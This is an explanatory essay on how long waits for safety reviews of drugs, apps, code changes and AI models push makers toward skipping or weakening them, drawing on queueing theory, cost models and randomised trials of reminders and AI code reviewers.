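# How slow safety reviews create pressure to bypass them

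## Safety reviews, their delays and the ways around them

In a safety review, someone checks a product for dangerous faults before its maker releases it. Drug regulators, app stores, software teams and AI developers all run such reviews. Reviews take time, so a maker waiting for an answer has a reason to want less checking. Whether the wait leads people to shorten, weaken or avoid the review is an old question in drug regulation and a newer one in software, where AI tools now produce code faster than people can read it.

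Some reviews are only advisory, so the maker may release the product whatever the findings. A gate is a review that the product has to pass before release. A delay at a gate harms the submitter, while much of the harm from a missed fault falls on other people. One game studio told Mobilegamer.biz that it had five apps waiting more than a week for Apple's approval, though Google had approved all five within 24 hours, and that such waits disrupted its release schedule (*App Store review times are being dragged down*, 2026). Friedman (2026), in *The App Store review process needs fixing*, lists scams that got past Apple's reviewers and harmed the people who installed them, including a fake version of the password manager LastPass.

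A submitter deciding whether to wait feels nearly all of the harm from waiting but only part of the harm from a missed fault. The division isn't exact, because patients also suffer when a good drug arrives late, and a company that ships a dangerous drug loses money through withdrawals and lawsuits.

### Queue time and examination time

Review latency is the time from submitting something for review to receiving a decision. It consists of queue time, when the submission is waiting to be examined, and examination time, when a person or a tool is examining it.

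Most of the delay in Apple's app review is time spent waiting in the queue. Runway, which sells tools for managing app releases, tracks its customers' submissions. Choicely's *How Long Does App Review Take?* (2026) reports Runway's averages for late September 2026 as about 7 hours 2 minutes waiting and 2 hours 21 minutes in review. An older snapshot of Runway's *App Store and TestFlight review times*, apparently from January 2025, showed 7 hours 46 minutes waiting and 58 minutes in review. Runway's customers are mostly established developers shipping updates, so newcomers probably face longer delays. Some submissions also take far longer than the average, and one in the older snapshot had waited 81 days. The time in review is only a rough measure of how long Apple spends examining an app, because a reviewer may not be working on it the whole time.

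Queueing and examination call for different remedies. An organisation can shorten a queue by hiring reviewers or automating, without anyone having to look less closely. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that the median wait for a first review by an AI tool was between one and five minutes on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. That figure doesn't show whether the tool finds what a person would have found. Cutting examination time is riskier. Sometimes a reviewer can work faster without checking less, because the submission is better documented or a tool does an hour's work in a minute. Otherwise the reviewer checks fewer things. On the September figures, skipping examination altogether would save an app's developer 2 hours 21 minutes. Sending the app straight to a reviewer would save three times as much time with no loss of thoroughness.

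Few organisations can split their own delays this way. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) analysed about 350,000 code reviews from open-source projects. It could measure when a reviewer first responded, but not when the reviewer started reading, so an answer after two days may mean the reviewer studied the change for two days or for ten minutes. On the projects that used Phabricator, one of the two review platforms in the study, the typical change spent 29 to 63 percent of its total time, depending on the project, idle or awaiting final touches after a reviewer had accepted it. That time falls outside review latency, but a programmer in a hurry may well blame "review" for it too.

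### Bypass and fast lanes

Bypass means any way of releasing a product without the examination that the gate exists to ensure. It takes five forms:

- Skipping: the maker releases with no examination at all. A programmer approves their own change on a project that requires a second person.
- Shortening: the examination goes ahead in less time than the work needs. OpenAI's cut in the time it gives testers before a model's release raises this worry.
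- Lowering the standard: the reviewer passes something that would earlier have failed. With a deadline a week away, a drug reviewer accepts safety data that would have gone back to the company a month before.
- Routing around: the product reaches users by a path, or in a form, that the reviewer never sees. A developer switches on a hidden feature after the app store has approved the app.
- Nominal approval: the record shows an approval with little or no examination behind it. A colleague clicks "approve" on a thousand-line change without opening it.

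Skipping a review is much easier to detect than routing around it, because skipping leaves a trace in the records. Kudrjavets and colleagues found that authors had accepted their own changes in about 18 percent of reviews on Gerrit, the other platform they studied, and in about 0.19 percent on Phabricator. These figures aren't a count of broken rules, because some projects let trusted, long-standing contributors accept their own changes. When developers route around a review, everything looks proper on the day of approval. Tsai (2026), in *The App Store Review Process Needs Fixing*, reproduces Friedman's point that many apps take their features and content from servers the developer controls, so an app can behave differently the day after Apple approves it.

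Nominal approval is the hardest to establish. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment. This pattern suggests nominal approval, but a careful reviewer may also have no comments on good code, and the rate at which the company reversed merged changes stayed flat.

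Unlike all of these, a fast lane is an official route with a shorter or lighter review for some submissions. Whoever runs the review adopts it openly and says who qualifies. Apple's *App Review* page offers expedited review to developers who need to fix a critical bug or whose app is tied to a dated event. According to Choicely, this moves the app up the queue without changing the standards. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system, RADAR, that goes further by reviewing low-risk code changes automatically, so that they no longer wait for a human reviewer. This alters the review itself, and its safety depends heavily on whether the code changes really are low-risk.

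A fast lane becomes a bypass when developers use it for submissions that do not meet its terms, such as a marketing launch presented as an urgent bug fix. This can also happen without cheating, if the organisation keeps widening the terms until products get an examination too light to catch the faults that the safety review was meant to find. People who agree on the facts may still disagree about where that point lies.

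### Four review systems

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It submits its clinical, chemical and manufacturing data, and the agency has 60 days to judge whether the application is complete enough to review. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the FDA then aims to act on 90 percent of standard applications within 10 months and 90 percent of priority applications within 6. This deadline, called the goal date, originated in a 1992 law under which companies pay fees towards the cost of review. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 estimates the median time from receipt to approval at 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones, about the sum of the filing period and the review goals. On preliminary figures, 68 percent of standard and 76 percent of priority applications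 from fiscal 2024 won approval in the first round. If a company fixes the problems and resubmits, the new review has a goal of two or six months. Selling an unapproved new drug is illegal, and the government can seize the product, go to court to stop sales, or prosecute, so a drug company can't easily avoid review. If delay causes bypass here, it would mostly occur inside the agency, through hurried reviews or a lower standard.

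Apple's App Review team reviews every app and update before it appears in the App Store, and developers who disagree with a decision can appeal to an App Review Board. Apple states that on average it reviews 90 percent of submissions in less than 24 hours. In October 2026, after a year in which submissions had risen sharply, it told Mobilegamer.biz that reviews took an average of 1.5 days for all apps and 14 hours for minor updates. If both statements hold for the same period, the slowest tenth of submissions must average more than six days. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* forbid hidden or dormant features, and the company threatens to remove the apps of developers who try to trick the review process and expel them from its developer programme. Developers can lawfully avoid App Store review by offering a service as a website. In the European Union and Japan, they can also distribute apps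 through other marketplaces, where Apple applies only some of its rules.

Code review inside a software team is far less formal. A programmer submits a pull request, a proposed change to the team's code, and one or more colleagues read it, comment, and accept or reject it. The reviewers have other work to do. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, and the median respondent reported spending 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Teams commonly expect an answer within a day. In the open-source records that Kudrjavets and colleagues analysed, which end in 2021 and so predate today's AI tools, the median time to a first response was 4 hours on Gerrit and 5 on Phabricator, and the median time to acceptance was 42 hours on Gerrit and 16 on Phabricator. Some teams configure their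 software to prevent merging without approval, some allow it for senior people, and in others the worst outcome may be an annoyed colleague. Unlike a drug applicant or an app developer, a company that reviews its own code suffers from both the delay and a good share of the faults.

Pre-deployment evaluation of AI models is the youngest of the four and the least settled. Before release, a developer's own staff test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as help with making biological weapons or breaking into computers, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving its users. Sometimes the developer also gives access to outside testers, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute. Testing can take days or months, with no standard length. The developer nearly always decides for itself whether the results are good enough. No American agency has to approve a model in the way that the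 FDA approves a drug. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and allows fines for those who don't, but it doesn't set up an approval step either. The evaluation is a gate only if the developer's own policy forbids release until the tests are complete. A developer that cuts the tests short may break its own promise and lose some trust, but it often faces no further penalty.

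### The claim and its rivals

The causal claim is that longer waits for safety review themselves cause more bypassing. If so, shortening the wait should reduce bypassing even if the submitter, the rules and the market stay the same. Four other explanations could also account for a link between long waits and bypassing.

Competition is the hardest of these causes to separate from delay. A company whose rival is about to launch loses more from each day of waiting, so the two work together. Delay is contributing if a shorter wait would reduce bypass with the rival still there. Competition can also act alone, because a company that fears a refusal has a reason to avoid even an instant review.

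Fees are easier to separate from review delays as a reason to avoid the App Store. The Next Web's *Vibe coding is flooding Apple’s App Store, and Apple is fighting back* notes that Apple takes 15 to 30 percent of in-app purchases and subscriptions. A developer who moves sales outside the store to keep that money would do so however quickly Apple reviewed the app.

Other submitters dislike the rule itself. The same article describes Anything, an app that let people build small tools by describing them in words. Apple's rules forbid apps from running new code that changes their features after review, and Apple removed Anything in March 2026. Faster review would not have helped, because the app's purpose conflicted with the rule.

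Understaffing is probably the most awkward rival explanation. When there are too few reviewers, queues grow and tired reviewers look less closely, so latency and nominal approval can rise together without either causing the other. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies the FDA, told Harvard Magazine that the agency needs more money for staff if it is to do its job on time. That funding would help with both problems. Careless approvals complicate the comparison further because they are quick, so an organisation in which review has decayed may report very short waiting times.

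No single kind of evidence can establish how delay affects people's willingness to bypass reviews. Theory can show when a rational submitter would rather break a rule than wait, but not how often those conditions occur. Experiments that assign waits at random come closest to isolating the effect of delay, but they usually involve small stakes and people who have no product to sell. Natural experiments, such as the 1992 drug law, involve real stakes, but a law rarely changes only one thing. The 1992 law introduced both deadlines and new funding.

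Operating records cover many decisions (196,212 pull requests in the study by He and colleagues), but they mostly show that someone approved, not whether that person looked. Case reports can reveal motives, which logs don't contain, but not how common those motives are, and the studios that complained to Mobilegamer.biz had good reason to emphasize how the wait harmed them. Company rollouts show that a check can get faster in practice, though the company chooses what goes through the new system. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* reports that the median review time was 35 percent lower for changes that RADAR handled than for changes that people reviewed. But RADAR handled the low-risk changes, which people would probably also have reviewed faster than the others.

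## Why queues grow and when waiting costs more than complying

### How a small rise in submissions becomes a long wait

A review team that can only just keep up with its work will usually have a long queue. Submissions arrive unevenly, and some take far longer to examine than others. A busy week leaves a backlog, and a team with little spare capacity needs many quiet weeks to clear it.

The simplest model of this treats the whole team as one reviewer. The University of Bristol's *Simple queueing models* (2012) sets out the assumptions. Submissions arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate. Examination times vary at random, with many short ones and a few very long ones (an exponential distribution). The reviewer takes submissions in order of arrival and never stops while any remain, and nobody gives up and leaves. If λ submissions arrive each day and the team has the capacity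 to examine μ, the average review latency T is

T = 1 / (μ − λ) days.

*The M/M/1 system*, a set of lecture notes from Eindhoven University of Technology, derives this in two steps. On average, a new submission has L others ahead of it, and it waits for all of their examinations and then its own. Each takes 1/μ of a day, so T = (L + 1)/μ. L also equals λ × T, because λ × T others arrive during the T days a submission stays, and in a steady queue the average number behind it when it leaves equals the average number ahead of it when it arrived. This relation, Little's law, holds for almost any queue that isn't growing without limit. Substituting it into the first equation gives the formula.

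For an invented team that can examine 10 submissions a day, the formula gives these long-run averages:

| Submissions a day | Average number waiting or under examination | Average review latency |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | half a day |
| 9 | 9 | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 19 | 2 days |
| 9.9 | 99 | 10 days |

A 10 percent rise in submissions, from 9 a day to 9.9, makes the wait ten times as long. Examination still takes a tenth of a day on average, so the whole increase is time spent in the queue.

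At 10 a day or more, the backlog keeps growing, so there is no long-run average. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026), in *The Final Bottleneck*, calls this an "accumulating failure" and thinks AI coding tools have pushed many software projects into it. His example is the open-source project OpenClaw, which had more than 2,500 open pull requests. Ronacher adds that after a while many waiting changes are too out of date to merge. If developers resubmit updated versions, the wait has created more work for the reviewers. At the company that He and colleagues followed, the load on each reviewer roughly doubled, so any team whose reviewers had been busy more than half the time would have exceeded its capacity unless they worked faster.

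When reviewers are close to capacity, a small increase in their speed can shorten waits as sharply as a small increase in submissions lengthens them. With 9.9 submissions a day, raising capacity from 10 to 11 cuts average latency from 10 days to less than one. An employer could add that capacity by hiring, but the reviewers could also add it themselves by spending less time on each submission. If ten examinations fill an eight-hour day, each takes 48 minutes, and cutting that to 43 would raise capacity to about 11. That's a strong temptation for a team with angry colleagues waiting, and no one could tell from the waiting times alone whether the missing five minutes had mattered.

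In this model, about one submission in seven takes more than twice the average time, and one in twenty takes more than three times the average, which is over a month when the average is ten days. A queue this close to its limit settles so slowly that the jump from 9 to 9.9 submissions a day would take years to have its full effect, although the wait would start to lengthen much sooner.

Real review teams have several reviewers, let urgent work jump the queue and speed up under pressure, so the formula is unsuitable for predicting an actual wait. But *The M/M/1 system* describes the steep rise near capacity as characteristic of almost every queueing system, because it comes from the randomness of arrivals and examination times.

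### When waiting pays

Suppose a firm has a finished product in a review queue and could release it without the examination. Purely on cost, it does better to wait if

daily cost of delay × days of waiting ≤ (chance that the review catches a serious fault × harm the firm itself would bear) + (chance that someone detects the bypass × penalty).

In an invented example, each day of delay costs a firm $1 million. The review has a 1 percent chance of catching a fault that would otherwise cost the firm $500 million, so it is worth $5 million to the firm. Bypassing the review carries a 50 percent chance of detection and a $20 million penalty, for an expected cost of $10 million. Complying is therefore worth $15 million, and the firm should be willing to wait up to 15 days.

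If the firm bears only a fifth of the harm and its customers bear the rest, the examination is worth only $1 million to the firm, and the break-even falls to 11 days. If the firm bears all the harm but a rival's coming launch raises the cost of delay to $3 million a day, the break-even is 5 days. With both changes, it is under 4 days.

If the review takes 10 days, the firm with no rival will wait, but the firm facing a rival launch won't. A regulator could keep the second firm in the queue by either halving the review to 5 days or raising the penalty from $20 million to $50 million. Better detection alone wouldn't be enough, because at the $20 million penalty the firm would wait only about 8 days even if it were certain to be caught.

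So penalties and liability can prevent bypass even when a review is slow, but they don't reduce the harm from the delay. In the example, the examination prevents an expected $5 million of harm. If the firm's losses from delay are also losses to society, a wait of more than 5 days costs society more than the examination saves. The penalty doesn't count toward society's losses because it only transfers money, but it keeps the firm waiting for up to 15 days. Heavy penalties can therefore hide the fact that a review is too slow, because everyone still complies. American drug companies accept waits of around a year partly because selling an unapproved drug is illegal, so their compliance is weak evidence about whether a year is the right length.

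The inequality assumes that each day of delay costs the same and that the firm knows how long it will wait, but neither is always true. A toy company loses far more from the day of delay that makes it miss Christmas than from any other. And in the queue model above, a firm that can't see its place in line should expect the same remaining wait however long it has already waited. If the average wait is 10 days and 10 days have passed without an answer, it should expect another 10. The firm then has to keep deciding whether to stay in the queue, which is a reason for reviewers to show firms their place in it.

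Submitters also differ, so as the wait grows, a growing share of them bypass review rather than all of them at once. Dey, Ghoshal and Lahiri (2018), in *Security Circumvention*, model this for employees who work around computer security rules. The more inconvenient a rule is, the more an employee gains by circumventing it. Employees circumvent the rule if that gain outweighs the expected penalty, the trouble of learning the trick and the moral discomfort of harming the employer. In the model, enforcement makes circumvention less attractive to everyone, while training corrects people's mistaken guesses about what they would gain and lose, which pulls their estimates towards the average.

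Training and enforcement can reinforce each other. With invented numbers in Dey and colleagues' formula, adding either one cuts the share of employees who circumvent a rule from a third to a sixth, and adding both cuts it to zero. But training helps only if the average employee is better off complying. If a delay grew so long that the average employee gained by circumventing, accurate information would increase circumvention. Dey and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, on the ground that such a rule would have little value. Anyone hoping to fix a slow review by explaining its importance should probably first check that the average employee is still better off complying.

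People don't always make such calculations well. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, recruited 150 online workers and gave them simulated bank accounts holding up to $5 of real money. They told each participant the risk of losing the balance to a simulated hacker, which was 1, 20 or 50 percent, and offered a login code sent by text message that would reduce it. Using the code took time, which they valued at an estimated wage. Slightly more than half of the choices were the better of the two options, and choosing at random would have got about half right. Participants chose better when the risk was higher. At the 20 percent risk, 58 percent chose the better option in the first round and 69 percent in the second. Participants tended to stick with their first choice.

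Serious faults are rare, so the decision to skip a safety review resembles the low-risk games, where people chose worst. A company with lawyers and millions of dollars at stake may well calculate better than someone with a $5 balance. Still, the inequality is more useful for predicting which way behaviour will move when waits or penalties change than for predicting exactly when a firm will give up. First choices also tended to persist, which suggests that some people who start bypassing reviews during a bad month will continue after the queue clears.

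### Drift and the compliance budget

Organisations rarely decide to abandon a safety check, but *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) explains how they can lose one without deciding to. Rasmussen drew on decades of research into industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory.

Rasmussen describes the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unacceptable to staff, or the work is no longer safe. People constantly make small changes to how they work to suit the day's conditions, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of molecules in a gas. Management's pressure to cut costs and the staff's tendency to reduce their effort both push these changes towards the safety boundary. Safety campaigns counter this, but only while somebody keeps them going.

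Several layers of protection make this drift harder to notice. If a plant has four safeguards and someone neglects one, nothing visible happens, because the other three still work. The neglect becomes normal, and people elsewhere may be neglecting the other three for similar reasons. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers, timetable and docking had each made savings that seemed sensible in their own area, and none could see how the savings combined. He argues that if someone had prevented the error that triggered the accident, another would probably have triggered it later.

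The same thing could easily happen in code review. A reviewer skims a change and approves it, and nothing breaks, partly because automated tests catch the worst errors. That makes the next skim easier to justify. Meanwhile, the people who maintain the tests may be relaxing them because they assume a colleague reads every change. A slow review adds to both of Rasmussen's pressures, since waiting costs the company money and chasing reviewers takes staff effort. But in his account the main driver is pressure for cost-effectiveness in a competitive market, and the same drift would happen in an organisation with no review queue.

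Rasmussen also warns against judging safety by counting broken rules. Workers almost never follow instructions exactly, and civil servants who want to strike without stopping work do so by following every rule. He prefers to show people where the safety boundary lies and let them practise working near it, because he expects a wide margin that nobody understands to wear away under pressure. This implies that submitters and reviewers should know which parts of a review catch dangerous faults, so that they don't cut those parts when time runs short.

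*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) examines why employees do or don't follow security policies. The researchers interviewed 17 people at two large companies and found that the decision depended on the burdens and benefits of compliance for the employee, and on the burdens and benefits the employee perceived for the company. They argue that each person has a limited budget for compliance, and that people follow the rules up to a threshold, beyond which compliance declines. Managers should therefore use this budget where it matters most, as they would a financial one.

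*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides that summarises this work, adds that the perceived burden matters more than the measured one, and that the burden accumulates over tasks. The break-even calculation above instead treats each review separately. If the budget idea is right, a one-day wait might be harmless by itself but lead people to bypass the review when it comes on top of a privacy form, a legal check and a training course. Removing a pointless form could then make people less likely to bypass the safety review, even if the review itself stayed the same. The idea is attractive, but 17 interviews can't show where the threshold lies, or even whether there is a sharp one.

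A larger study of 118 interviews at a multinational company, *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014), gives it some support. Thirty-eight employees said that slow IT support or slow set-up of secure access sometimes forced them to find their own solutions. Thirteen mentioned that people used colleagues' accounts while waiting for access. One new team member waited about four months for his access, using other people's logins in the meantime, and was about to leave when he received it.

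Of the 118 employees, 108 said they took active steps to protect the company's information, and many tried to make their workarounds reasonably safe. One copied files onto an unencrypted memory stick and then deleted them, which probably felt more secure than it was. The employees had volunteered for the interviews, and people who break a rule have a reason to blame the delay, so a third isn't a reliable estimate of how common this is. The rules also controlled access to systems and data, and the stakes are larger when a product is held up before release. Still, the study shows that some people gave the wait itself as their reason for working around the rules.

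### Two feedback loops

Bypass shortens the queue for everyone who stays in it. The University of Bristol's notes include a version of the single-reviewer model that shows how large this effect can be. An arriving customer always joins if nobody is ahead, but the chance of joining falls to a half with one person ahead and a tenth with nine. In the textbook model, customers who don't join leave. In a safety review, they can represent submitters who release without a review.

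In the original model, with capacity for 10 examinations a day and 9.9 submissions a day, average latency was 10 days. When people can leave the queue, it falls to about a sixth of a day, or a little over an hour of working time. That latency looks excellent, but more than a third of the products go out unexamined. If submissions double to about 20 a day, latency is still only about a quarter of a day, but 57 percent of products go out unexamined.

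The submitters in this version are very impatient, and more patient ones would bypass review less and wait longer. Even so, any growth in submissions, like the growth in code volume at Meta, can increase bypassing while barely changing the waiting time. A manager who watches only the waiting time may conclude that the team doesn't need more reviewers.

In the other loop, failures lead to responses that make the queue longer. A product that skipped review causes harm, and the people in charge add new rules. If the rules add 10 percent to the time each examination takes, a team that could do 10 a day can now do about 9.1. At 9 submissions a day, average latency rises from 1 day to 11. Managers may instead close the route that people used to avoid review. In the impatient-submitter example, that would send the missing third back into the queue, and the average delay would start rising towards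 its old level of 10 days. Either response gives the next submitter a stronger reason to avoid review, unless the penalty for doing so has risen too.

Kirlappos and colleagues describe organisations' security policymaking as "mostly reactive, driven by past failures", though this comes from their account of the field and not from their interviews. In the interviews, eight employees said that nobody seemed to take notice when they reported security problems, which suggests why new rules might ignore the causes of bypass. Rasmussen gives another reason. Ordinary practice always departs from the written rules, so after an accident investigators can nearly always find someone who broke one, and they can easily stop there and blame human error.

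None of this work measured a review's waiting time before and after a failure, so the second loop is plausible but has little direct evidence. An organisation might avoid the loop by hiring reviewers after a failure, which would shorten the wait and reduce the reason for bypass. That response is less likely because the relief from bypass is immediate, while the failure may come months or years later, when everyone is used to a short queue and a small review team.

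### Telling delay apart from competition

Competition can lead firms to bypass review even when it is instant, for example when a firm fears a refusal or wants its safety staff to work on the product instead. Competition and delay also tend to rise together, because when a market booms, more firms submit products, which lengthens the queue and gives each firm more rivals. A study that only compared busy years with quiet ones would therefore find more bypass in the busy years whether delay or competition was the cause.

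In the break-even example, the rival and the slow review often can't be separated as causes of bypassing, even in principle. The firm waits up to 15 days without the rival and up to 5 days with it. With or without the rival, it waits for a 3-day review and bypasses a 20-day one. If the review takes between 5 and 15 days, the firm bypasses it only because both causes are present, so removing the rival or cutting the review to 5 days would make the firm comply.

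It would be most informative to see whether people bypass review more when the wait is longer and competition is unchanged. Queues lengthen when reviewers fall ill, go on holiday or leave, and these absences don't change any rival's plans. If programmers on the same product merged more code without approval in the weeks when their usual reviewer was away, delay would be the likely explanation, unless they skipped review just as often when an answer came within the hour. Drug approval offers a related test inside the agency, because approvals cluster just before review deadlines, which are unrelated to competitors' launches.

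A correlation between waits and bypass could mislead badly, because bypass shortens the queue. Among teams with similar workloads, the ones that bypass most could have the shortest waits, and a researcher might conclude that delay does no harm. It therefore helps to study differences in waiting time that have an outside cause, such as a reviewer's illness. But an absence also overloads the remaining reviewers, who may approve more changes without properly reviewing them, even if no submitter minds waiting. Researchers would do better to count the changes that submitters merged without any approval, since that is the submitter's own decision.

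The employees who borrowed logins in the study by Kirlappos and colleagues weren't racing another company to market. They couldn't get access to the systems they needed for their work. Their managers may have passed on competitive pressure, as Rasmussen would expect, but a colleague's password was useful mainly because the official one took so long to arrive. This is fairly good evidence that waiting can lead people to break a rule even without a race between firms. It doesn't show how much waiting adds when firms are racing, as most app developers and AI companies are.

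## Experiments on waiting and on faster reviews

Researchers have rarely assigned people at random to wait for anything like a safety check. They have more often tried to speed up reviews, usually code reviews at large companies, where software can easily handle different code changes in different ways.

### Ten-second delays and cheating

In early 2010, Egelman, Molnar and colleagues recruited 800 people for the study *Please Continue to Hold* through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker was offered 11 cents to count how often the word "said" appeared in ten pages of James Joyce's *Ulysses*. They read the pages in a document viewer that they believed they were testing. The viewer had no search function or page numbers, and workers could submit an answer at any time. The researchers classified anyone who answered without reaching the tenth page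 as a cheater.

Everyone waited ten seconds for the first page. The control group then turned pages freely, while the other seven groups waited another ten seconds for each new page. An honest worker in those seven groups waited about a minute and a half in all. The groups differed in the label on the progress bar and in what they read before starting.

| Label during the waits | Text beforehand | Workers | Cheated |
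|---|---|---|---|
| None (no further waits) | General | 119 | 12.6% |
| "Loading" | General | 91 | 26.4% |
| "Performing security scan" | General | 87 | 28.7% |
| "Performing security scan" | Virus danger | 103 | 17.5% |
| "Adjusting document width" | General | 88 | 29.5% |
| "Adjusting document width" | Resizing feature | 100 | 27.0% |
| "Adjusting document width" | Virus danger | 104 | 24.0% |
| A message about downloading | General | 108 | 26.9% |

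A delay labelled only "Loading" roughly doubled cheating. Calling it a security scan didn't help by itself, but workers cheated much less if they had first read that online documents can carry viruses and that the viewer scans for them. The same warning had little effect when the progress bar's label was about document width instead, so the warning had to match the reason shown for the delay.

The evidence that a concrete reason helps is weaker than the evidence that delay does harm. Egelman and colleagues found significant differences when they tested all the groups together, but chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the vague and concrete security explanations about one time in fifteen. The experiment also doesn't show that a concrete explanation cancels the effect of waiting. Workers who got the concrete explanation still cheated 5 percentage points more than the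 control group, and with groups this small the true gap could plausibly be anything from zero to 14 points.

The explanation doesn't seem to have worked by making the waits feel shorter. In a follow-up survey, workers who had read the virus warning and seen the matching label rated the viewer's speed at 3.65 out of 5, close to the "Loading" group's 3.53 and well below the control group's 4.38. Egelman and colleagues suggest that these workers may have felt they owed something to software that was protecting them. If so, the result may not apply well to safety reviews, because the supposed scan protected the person who was waiting, whereas an app or drug review mostly protects other people.

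Some workers gave up instead of cheating. In the first half of the experiment, which covered the first four rows of the table, 55 people began the task but submitted nothing. The researchers didn't record which groups these people were in, so we can't compare drop-out rates between conditions. The control group had the most finishers, as one would expect if waiting drove people away, but chance would produce a split that uneven about one time in ten. If impatient workers did leave, the cheating rates understate how much the delay put people off.

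The doubling shouldn't be treated as a general rate, because the researchers designed the task to produce cheating. In an earlier pilot with five pages of *Alice in Wonderland* and visible page numbers, only 2 of 100 workers clearly cheated. The researchers then switched to a longer, harder text and hid the page numbers to frustrate people more. That fits the idea that people wait more patiently when they can see how much is left, though the researchers changed several things at once. The second four groups took part about three weeks after the first four and had no control group of their own. Every delay lasted ten seconds, so the experiment can't show whether longer waits cause more cheating.

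### Reminders and named reviewers

Companies have also studied the question by shortening waits. *Nudge* (Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues, 2020) describes a Microsoft tool that predicts how long a pull request should take and posts a reminder when it takes longer. The full version identifies whether the author or a reviewer is causing the delay and addresses the reminder to that person. If someone has worked on the change recently, the tool waits at least a day before sending a reminder.

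Over nine months, Microsoft randomly assigned 12,356 overdue pull requests in 147 code repositories to receive no reminder, a basic reminder based only on a prediction, or a reminder from the full version of the tool. Pull requests with no reminder stayed open for 197 hours on average. The basic reminder cut this to 113 hours, and the full version cut it to 78. Developers marked most of the basic reminders as unhelpful, often because the tool had reminded the wrong person, but they responded favourably to 73 percent of the reminders from the full version.

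Those hours run from when someone opens a pull request until someone merges or abandons it, so they include time when the reviewer has nothing to do. The researchers examined 200 pull requests that had been open for at least two weeks and found that 130 were waiting for the author and 70 for a reviewer. Some of the improvement therefore came from getting authors to finish their work, and a team may be wrong to blame its reviewers for slow releases.

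Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues argue that reminders only move work earlier and so shouldn't make reviews worse. They admit that people might rush, and they leave the effect on quality to future work. The trial shows that reminders reduce delay, but it can't rule out that part of the reduction came from nominal approvals.

Meta's *Using Nudges to Accelerate Code Reviews at Scale* (2022) describes a trial of a bot that messages reviewers when nobody has acted on a code change for 24 hours, choosing the people most likely to respond. According to DX's summary of the research, *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges*, the trial lasted 28 days, with about 15,000 developers in the reminder group and 16,000 in the control group. Meta assigned whole clusters of people who often review one another's code to the same group, because a reminder sent to one developer shortens the wait for another.

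At Meta, average time in review fell by 6.8 percent, reviewers first responded 9.9 percent sooner, and the share of diffs taking more than three days fell by about 12 percent. These effects are much smaller than Microsoft's, probably because Meta averaged over all diffs, most of which never needed a reminder, while Microsoft counted only overdue ones.

As a safeguard, Meta measured how long reviewers spent looking at each diff. Meta (2022) explained in a blog post that more rubber-stamping would reduce this time. The average didn't change significantly, which is some evidence that attention didn't fall sharply overall. But the average includes the many diffs that got no reminder, so it could hide hurried reviews among the few that did. It also doesn't measure whether reviewers found as many faults.

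Meta's survey data are also relevant to the compliance budget, which assumes that people stop complying past some threshold. DX reports that developers' dissatisfaction rose steadily with the length of their slowest reviews, without a sudden jump. Dissatisfied developers may still follow the rules, so these data don't rule out a threshold for compliance.

*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports three randomised trials at Meta, only one of which shortened reviews. In the first, on 82,000 code changes, a new system recommended reviewers more accurately, but time in review stayed about the same. The second tried to spread the work more evenly among reviewers. It didn't shorten reviews either, and so failed to replicate an earlier Microsoft result. The third addressed changes sent to a whole team, where each member can assume that somebody else will do the review. Naming one person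 as well as the team cut review time by 11.6 percent, and reviewers spent as long looking at the code as before.

This is probably the most encouraging result on speed. Meta removed queue time by making clear whose job the review was. It added no reviewers, and there was no measurable drop in examination time.

### AI reviewers

The early evidence on AI reviewers was less impressive and is now mainly of historical interest. In July 2023, Google gave a random half of its developers AutoCommenter, a tool that points out departures from good coding practice. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) found no significant change in the length of reviews, the time developers actively spent on them or the number of rounds of comments. The model could take in only about 200 lines of code at once, and in tests before the trial it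 commented on roughly 4 percent of changed files, so it was unlikely to change the average.

*DeputyDev* (Khare, Saini and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect from a trial at the Indian healthcare company TATA 1mg in the summer of 2024. For 30 days, the company sent a third of its pull requests to an AI reviewer before a human one and kept two control groups without the AI reviewer. After exclusions, each group contained about 240 pull requests. Reviews took an average of 198 hours with the tool, compared with 240 and 278 hours in the control groups.

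The two control groups received the same treatment, but their averages differed by 39 hours, almost as much as the 42 hours between the AI group and the nearer control group. A few extremely slow pull requests dominate these averages. The medians are better evidence for the tool, at about 25 minutes with it and 46 or 47 without. But the company sells the tool, and its analysis left out the largest quarter of changes, which are often the hardest to review. It also did not measure faults missed or caught.

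AI can also slow reviews down. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, tested a Meta system that reads a reviewer's comment and writes code to fix the problem. In a randomised trial, reviews took over 5 percent longer because reviewers stopped to check the AI's suggestions. Meta then collapsed the suggestions for reviewers while still showing them to code authors, and the slowdown disappeared in a second trial. This needn't mean less scrutiny, since reviewers can still inspect any fix an author adopts, but the trials measured only review time, so they don't show whether more faults got through.

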